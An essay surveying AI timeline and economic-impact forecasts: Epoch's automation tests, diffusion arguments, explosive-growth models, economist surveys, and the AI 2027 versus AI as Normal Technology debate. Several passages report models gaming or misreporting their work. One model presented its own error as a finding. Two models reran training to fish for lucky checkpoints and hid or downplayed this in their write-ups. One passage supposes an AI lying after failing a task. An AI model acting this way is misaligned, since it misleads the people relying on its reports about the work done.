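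Paid work has proved harder for AI than games. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

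### Epoch's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI on several of his own work tasks, and it failed them all. One was to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites, and it got the footnotes badly wrong. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI could do this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

The institute then built a larger test with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked six models in October against the standards for employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that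 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. That failure supports Patel's view, because learning from examples in the instructions is the usual substitute for learning on the job.

In November Hong tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's general index of capability. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

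If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month. The average may understate progress, since Epoch removed a chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But the remaining 18 points may include most of the difficulty. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automation.

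### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Another Epoch test is directly relevant to whether AI can supply missing ideas. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better technique for the later stages of a model's training. They compared the results with a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

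Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

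Benson-Tilsen could cite this as evidence that new ideas are the obstacle, but Owen and Bye conclude that carrying ideas out is a bottleneck too. Newer models had probably been trained on the paper and could evidently recall its details, yet they still failed to match the original result. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers publish the techniques that work, and most people given 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have found this one either.

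The models look much stronger when someone else sets the problem and does the programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured models' research taste, meaning how well they choose experiments and interpret the results, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much sequential computation counts as having twice the expert's taste. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts, and the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

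TasteVal deliberately leaves out the choice of problem and gives models a score to aim at. With that score, models can now beat experts at deciding what to try next. The failures in Epoch's tests mostly involve a different skill, judging one's own work without a score. Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, Fable 5 passed off luck as progress, and several models preferred their own work to something better. One weakness may therefore explain much of what looks like a long list of missing capabilities, as Barnett would hope, but we still wouldn't know how hard it is to fix.

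The evidence on whether abilities carry over is thinner. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Leading in mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee leading in software engineering. Models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other, but companies train them in both, so the abilities could improve together without either helping the other. To measure how much carries over, researchers would have to train a model in one subject alone and see what else improved.

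### How a belief about scaling affects the estimate

People who think scaling will suffice can predict when each missing ability will arrive by estimating when the inputs will be large enough. Forecasts from people who don't think so usually span a wider range of dates and are often later.

Yet a person can accept much of the case for scaling and still think the remaining problems are very hard. Erdil gave a 20 to 25% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030 if progress depends mainly on computation, and about 15% without that assumption. He thought even 10^30 operations might not be enough, and that some skills might depend on real-world data, which built up over billions of years of evolution and which companies can collect only slowly and at great expense. Conversely, Richard Sutton rejects language models but expects their replacement fairly soon.

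Erdil, Barnett and Patel all expected the chance of a breakthrough per year to be highest in the near future and to fall in the 2030s, because companies can't keep multiplying their computation for much longer. Patel called his timeline "this decade or bust", though he meant only that the chance per year would drop. Jared Kaplan has said that algorithms have dominated recent progress, which weakens this reasoning. If better methods also produced much of the progress made while computation grew by Erdil's nine orders of magnitude, the next ability may not require another thousandfold increase. A forecaster who accepts this has reason to expect the next gap to close sooner, and less reason to expect progress to fade when the growth in chips does.

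## How fast AI spreads through the economy

In 2025, Ege Erdil forecast AI that can do any remote job around 2055 and fast economic growth about five years later, around 2060. Both dates were late because he thought the capabilities would take decades to arrive. Someone else might expect the same capabilities by 2030 and still think the economy will take until 2060 to change. That person's AGI date would be 25 years earlier than Erdil's, even though both expect the economy to be transformed at the same time.

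### When AI can do the work and when it does

Scott Alexander forecasts AGI's arrival and its adoption separately in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His "diffusion gap" is the time from then until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

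Adding the two medians gives a rough combined median of 2044. If the two estimates were independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then spreads within three years would be 1 in 16. Alexander probably shouldn't treat them as independent, because he thinks very capable AI could manage its own adoption. A company that buys computers needs an IT department and specialist software, but AGI could connect itself to the company's systems and plan the staff training.

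He bases his ten-year median on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, so he halves the figure. Almost all the probability he puts on a gap of more than ten years comes from regulation, but he notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

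Alexander also wrote that the late timelines at Epoch AI seemed to depend mostly on diffusion being hard, then added that someone from Epoch had told him this was not true. Such a mistake is easy to make when forecasters mostly quote dates for economic effects. Milestones differ in how much has to happen outside the company that builds the AI:

| Milestone | What has to happen outside the company |
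|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Nothing |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Nothing |
| Alexander's AGI | Nothing |
| LEAP's AGI | The system goes on sale under a price cap, and most panelists agree that it qualifies |
| AI does half of knowledge work | Employers hand over the work, and regulators let them |
| Growth above 5% a year | Enough sectors change to move the total |

### Four stages and what slows each one

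Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. A slide deck by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure progress, and the things that limit its speed:

| Stage | Example | Measured by | Slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
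| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

When a model passes the bar exam, that is progress at the first stage. But legal work differs from exam questions, and a product that sometimes invents cases is of limited use to lawyers. At the third stage, people may not notice the capabilities available to them. AI as Normal Technology reports that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Users' habits had held the technology back, but a better product got around them.

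The fourth stage is harder to speed up. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rearranged the machines and the work around them. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades, and says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists can do that AI can't.

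Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that more capable AI will not remove the barriers to diffusion. That seems too strong for the middle two stages, because reliability is itself a capability and people learn to use an AI faster when it understands what they want. The conclusion is much more convincing for the last stage, where a hospital board or a legislature has to make a decision that AI can't make for it, however intelligent the software is.

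### How slow sectors hold back growth

Even very fast progress in one part of an economy can have only a modest effect on the whole. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services such as health care keep getting more expensive.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half doing office work and half doing hands-on work. People always want the two in equal amounts. Each worker produces one unit, so the economy produces 50 pairs. Over the next decade, AI makes office workers ten times as productive. Nine workers can now supply all the office work needed, and the other 91 do hands-on work, so the economy produces about 91 pairs. Output has risen by 82%, or 6.2% a year. In the following decade, AI makes office workers ten times as productive again. This frees only another eight workers, and output grows by 0.9% a year, although AI has improved as fast as before.

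However good AI becomes at office work, this economy can never produce more than 100 pairs, twice its original output. The ceiling depends on how much of the work AI can't do. If that share were 10% at the start, output could rise tenfold, and if it were 1%, a hundredfold. Reaching the tenfold ceiling in 20 years would take growth of 12% a year. The example makes the extreme assumption that people never replace one kind of work with the other, but even without that assumption, small differences of opinion about what AI will be unable to do can produce large differences in forecast growth.

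### AI that replaces workers outright

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what happens when almost no work still requires people. It defines growth as explosive if the world's output in a year is more than 130% of its highest previous level. The main limit on growth is that an economy can invest part of its output to build more factories but not to create more workers. If AI can flexibly replace workers, investment can expand the workforce too, which removes that limit.

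Their first argument uses a standard model in which output is Y = A × K^β. K is capital, which now includes the computers that do the work of people, and A is the level of technology. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Research also raises A, but ideas get harder to find, and estimates for the American economy imply that doubling research investment eventually multiplies A by only 2^0.32, or 1.25. Growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, which requires β + 0.32 to exceed 1, so β must be above 0.68. At a β of 0.9, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.3, and reinvesting the extra output allows a larger increase in inputs next time.

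The second argument doesn't require technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, and estimate from hardware prices that this would cost about $15,000. In their model, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If an AI worker costs $15,000, s has to be about 20%, which is normal for a Western country, but it would have to be 46% if the cost were $50,000. They find that delays of a few years in building the AI workers reduce the growth rate only slightly.

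They also argue that if AI took over a large share of tasks within a few years, the jump in output could count as explosive growth by itself, even if growth then slowed.

This is a good reply to the four stages on products and learning curves, because an AI worker that needs no special product and trains itself avoids most of the delay. It also answers the Baumol effect if AI can do the hands-on work too. But the $15,000 covers only computation and electricity. Half the workers in the example above would also need robot bodies, and the estimate doesn't include what those would cost or how fast anyone could build them.

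Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and list regulation and limits on land and energy among the things that could prevent it. They argue that stopping it by regulation would probably take lasting cooperation between countries, because a country that defected would gain so much.

Epoch AI later built a fuller model called GATE, which *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. With its default settings, GATE produces growth of 30% a year by 2035, but its lead author, Erdil, has said he doesn't expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

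### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the economy assuming that the capabilities arrive. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average. Only a small fraction of the invited experts took part, so Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists to match the invited group by experience and continent.

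Participants considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
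- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, outdo every freelance programmer and paralegal, and write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

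Participants then forecast the American economy, first allowing for everything they believed and then assuming the rapid scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth over the five years up to each date, and of the share of adults who work or are looking for work in 2050, which was about 62% at the time of the survey:

| | Growth to 2030 | If rapid | Growth to 2050 | If rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050, if rapid |
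|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

"AI experts" here means the company employees and policy researchers combined. Even they expect growth of only 5.3% twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. The economists' growth forecast of 3.5% is below the 1951 to 1973 average of about 4%. The economists also expect the wealthiest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour-force participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest mainly to an ageing population.

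The reason the economists gave most often for expecting so little growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. On the estimate that Karger and colleagues use as a baseline, generative AI assisted about 3% of American work hours in 2024. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect it to assist 24% of hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They therefore expect over a third of work hours to go without AI in 2050, even in a scenario where it does most work better than people at no greater cost.

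Erdil and Besiroglu would say that economists who make such forecasts aren't taking the scenario seriously. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data they were shown while answering. But the economists also thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. Their median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress included a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

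### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast capabilities will improve, and much less over how fast people will adopt AI or how well it can substitute for human services.

The published forecasts fit his view fairly well. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14, which add between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu. He takes an estimate that AI can affect 20% of tasks and assumes that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will be profitable within ten years. Saving 27% of the labour costs on these tasks, when labour makes up about 57% of all costs, raises productivity by 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year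 by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different assumptions about what AI can do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also gives first place to the question of which jobs AI can automate.

Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their own participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the forecasters' probabilities, then picking a forecaster, then drawing a growth rate from the range that this forecaster considers possible. The variance of the result splits into four parts. For the economists they are:

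| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

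Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty that each economist acknowledges. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about what would happen within a given scenario rather than which scenario will occur. Disagreement among AI experts follows the same pattern. In their forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 61.7% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.7%.

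The method could have given a different answer. In an example of how it works, Karger and colleagues invent two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect about 2% growth otherwise. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario makes up only 3%.

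The real economists differ because they don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect it to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by about 0.13 points. If they believed rapid progress would bring growth of 20%, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by more than two points. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who do believe this, even though he is wrong about these economists.

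"Disagreement within a scenario" also covers more than disagreement about the effects of AI. Karger and colleagues had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one, and this combined scenario accounts for about two-thirds of the 16.1% for growth in 2030. Economists may disagree about growth within it because of trade wars or the birth rate. Some may also disagree about capabilities, that is, whether progress will be slow or moderate. But the medians for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so disagreement about capabilities probably explains little of the total.

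Karger and colleagues decompose forecasts of growth, jobs, incomes and wealth. Nobody in the study gave a date for AGI, so none of these percentages measures disagreement about when it will arrive. The economists did disagree about capabilities when asked directly. A quarter gave the slow scenario a 16.8% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

The study shows that the two kinds of belief are only loosely related. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely tended to forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal with those of their colleagues. The LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but still forecast growth of 2.5% to 2030.

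### Adoption and growth so far

Measures of AI adoption vary widely depending on what they count. Cunningham lists an OECD forecast in which fewer than 5% of American firms used AI in early 2024. He also lists one from the European Central Bank in which 75% of large firms in the euro area use AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees use it regularly. Alexander looks instead at revenue, which has grown faster for AI companies than it did for PC companies at the same stage.

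The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. According to figures Narayanan cites, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

AI's effect on the whole economy is hard to find. American GDP grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect it to grow barely faster through 2030. The IT boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American occupations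 had fallen by 13% in relative terms. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but no strong link between the fall and firms' adoption of AI. Someone who believes in the four stages would expect roughly these results while adoption is well ahead of adaptation.

People who expect AGI to spread quickly can accept all these figures. Today's AI still needs a person to set it up and check its work, so slow gains from it are weak evidence about AI that needs neither. The figures are better evidence about the next few years. A more informative test would be whether a large improvement in reliability shortens the time between a company's first purchase and a change in its costs. If it doesn't, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability can't remove the barriers will look much stronger.

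### How slow diffusion could delay AGI itself

Slow diffusion could delay AGI as well as affect what happens after it. If businesses were slow to find uses for better models, they would not provide the revenue that pays for the next ones.

Customers also give AI experience to learn from. Narayanan thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people let it work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed cars on the road to improve the software, and better software before the cars were allowed on more roads. Dwarkesh Patel's example of a biologist who needs an AI to recognise one kind of cell shows the same difficulty in a single laboratory.

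AI research is the main exception to slow adoption. An AI company can use a new model on its own code the same day, without a regulator's approval or a customer's consent. Slow adoption in hospitals therefore gives forecasters little reason to change their AGI date if they think automated research can supply the abilities AI still lacks. They should move the date later if they think those abilities have to come from experience in hospitals.

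## How two complete worldviews hold together: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups published opposed accounts of AI's future two weeks apart. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which an American company automates its own research and by December 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

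Neither account quite forecasts a date for AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, their co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as a roughly 80th-percentile fast scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor said they were stating a worldview, not defending a proposition, and gave no dates. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander guessed that they meant a gap of 50 to 100 years, because they had compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have predicted electricity.

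### From faster coding to superintelligence

The company in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, begins by scaling. It trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 and designs it to help with AI research. Each model then helps to build the next:

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist researchers with code | 1.5 times as fast |
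| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as top engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outdo every human programmer | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Outdo every human AI researcher | 50 times |

AI 2027 already allows for bottlenecks in these figures. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks. Growth in computing power normally accounts for about half of AI progress, and it continues at its usual rate. So when algorithms improve ten times as fast in June, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

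In the story, the automated researchers also come up with the missing ideas. They find a way for models to reason and remember without writing their thoughts down as text. They also improve a training method in which one model uses a lot of computation to find good answers and a new model then learns to reach the same answers with less. By September, they have narrowed the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people.

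AI 2027's fast takeoff depends heavily on AI speeding up research. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that humans working without AI help, and with no increase in training computation, would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. If AI makes algorithmic progress five times as fast, four years of work takes under ten months. In the scenario, the step from coder to researcher takes five months, from March to August 2027. Someone who accepted the March date but assumed no speed-up would expect the superhuman researcher in 2031.

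AI 2027 depends very little on fast diffusion. In its scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for much of 2027, and the Defense Department's bureaucracy slows its integration of AI. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander named AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most. He expects superintelligence, once it exists, to help with the other barriers to adoption, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

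### Learning from the outside world

*Lab vs. Life* contrasts this isolated development with Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, in which progress comes from feedback between research and real-world use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss both the wait for real-world experience and people's reluctance to be test subjects for a product that still has faults. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even tighter limits on gaining new scientific and social knowledge, because this can require drug trials or economic policy experiments that societies will not let AI companies expand quickly.

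AI as Normal Technology expects some abilities to arrive slowly, partly because diffusion is slow. In AI 2027, capability mainly influences diffusion rather than the reverse.

| | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Takes AI far enough to automate coding, after which AI finds better algorithms | Raises test scores, but many valuable abilities need experience outside the lab |
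| Intelligence | AI can have far more of it than people | People owe their abilities to their tools, including AI |
| Missing capabilities | A few years of human research, which AI does in months | Slow to arrive where mistakes are costly |
| Diffusion | Needed early in only a few organisations | Takes decades, and better AI can't remove the main barriers |

Alexander thinks the argument about feedback assumes that AI will keep learning inefficiently. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He sees no reason AI couldn't learn as efficiently as a teenager, or more so. A nativist could reply that the teenager was born with much of what driving requires, although automated research might find a substitute. The two sides' beliefs about diffusion thus depend partly on their beliefs about learning.

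### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be wrong wholesale, if at all

In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two positions risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

Some arithmetic shows why that could be so. Suppose a worldview leads to five predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true. If they are independent, the chance that all five come true is 33%, the chance that all five fail is 0.03%, and there is a good chance that one or two fail. If all five follow from one claim that is 80% likely, and fail without it, the chance that all five come true is 80% and the chance that all five fail is 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic predictions are closer to the second case, because they depend heavily on the claim that AI has its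 effects when people deploy it, and that better technical design can't remove the barriers to deployment.

But the guide also says it is coherent to accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, because the two have little in common once one accepts a few basic premises. The journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), does roughly this. In their May 2026 response, Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agrees with them about slow effects on jobs but thinks the risks may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a criminal with an AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar concession about the labour market in 2035 but rejects the label "normal".

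Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about jobs and wrong about danger. But they would be wrong about both if their arguments about jobs and danger shared a premise that turned out to be false, such as their view that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

### Fast capabilities with slow diffusion

Thompson's position leaves the economic argument intact, so testing the warning about mixing requires a position that accepts only part of that argument. For example, a forecaster might expect one company to have AI better than top experts at all cognitive work by 2030, but not expect AI to do half of all office work until 2055.

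A forecaster might expect AI to have the abilities for many jobs by 2030, but expect hospitals and law firms to adopt it much later. Narayanan would ask her how the AI learned those jobs when hardly anyone was letting it do them. She has to think that simulated tasks, existing records and automated research can supply the missing abilities, and that early customers such as software companies will pay for enough chips. She would contradict herself if she also thought AI needed years of experience in ordinary workplaces to gain those abilities.

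Alexander would ask why such capable AI couldn't get itself adopted. She could reply that licensing laws, liability rules and hospital boards leave the decision to people, who can refuse good advice indefinitely. This is easy to believe for five or ten years. Over 25 years, though, new firms that relied on AI from the start would compete with the reluctant ones, and countries that allowed this could pull ahead of the rest. To defend her view over that period, she would need to expect strong regulation in most large economies, or a company that kept its AI to itself.

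So her position is consistent, but she has to agree with the AI 2027 team that a laboratory can develop the abilities largely by itself, and with Narayanan and Kapoor that intelligence can't remove the barriers. The longer the gap she expects, the more those barriers have to withstand.

Some people hold milder versions of this view. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even if models improve quickly, automating the economy still has to overcome court cases, regulation and old computer systems. Alexander's ten-year median for the diffusion gap is another example.

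### Disagreement about the cruxes

Alexander's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about recursive self-improvement, which he complains they treat as a side issue. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he quotes their claim that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

They also doubt that the speed-up will be so large. The number of AI publications has been doubling in under two years, but Johan Chu and James Evans, whom they cite, analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of the research, with no sudden moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander replies that his group's curves have no jumps either, but that a continuous curve can still be dangerously steep.

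Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide to AI as Normal Technology that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, though they don't regard it as a crux. They also wrote in the guide, in September 2025, that the AI community was nowhere close to it. A year later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. That is close to the pace in AI 2027 for January 2027, when algorithms improve three times as fast and computing power grows as usual. But a one-off doubling is also compatible with the gradual increase that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It should make them less confident that AI is nowhere close to self-improvement, but it provides little evidence about the barriers outside the company.

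They reacted in much the same way when evidence seemed to favour them. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many people. They found this strange, because their case for slow effects doesn't depend on capabilities ceasing to improve. By the same reasoning, they said, a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views. They even counted GPT-5 as a success, because OpenAI had focused on making it easier to use, and they saw companies shifting their attention from models to products and adoption. OpenAI's engineers were by then working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tasks such as advice about pesticides.

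Anyone who adopted the view in "AI as Normal Technology" because GPT-5 was weak would have had reason to abandon it when stronger models arrived in 2026, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right to be wary of such converts. But their indifference to breakthroughs is justified only for their claim about economic effects. They also think that some abilities require feedback from the outside world. If a laboratory produced those abilities by training models on simulated tasks, that would be evidence against the second claim.

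### The workshop that couldn't find a near-term disagreement

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he published in November 2025 with Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor.

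The statement concerns "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. All six expected AI to remain a normal technology before strong AGI. They also agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, things would not be normal at all. Their agreement doesn't cover the forecaster's case above, in which the AI exists but has hardly been deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor might not call that AI strong AGI, because they consider strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment.

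Part of the agreement comes from the wording. All six thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely". Their medians at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. If one person gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 1%, both can agree that it probably won't. If it hasn't arrived by then, the odds shift towards the second person's view by a factor of only 1.65 (0.99 divided by 0.60). If it has, they shift towards the first person's view by a factor of 40.

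The prediction about benchmarks has held up well. The six thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had added that such scores wouldn't make the underlying jobs easy to automate, and Epoch AI's failure to automate its own work supports them so far.

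They also agreed that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. This was already in doubt by May 2026, when Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

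Reliability is still an open question. None of the six would have been very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. They were thinking of occasional spectacular failures, such as an AI that gets lost on a website, books nothing and then lies about it. Astra's results on computer use are easily compatible with such failures.

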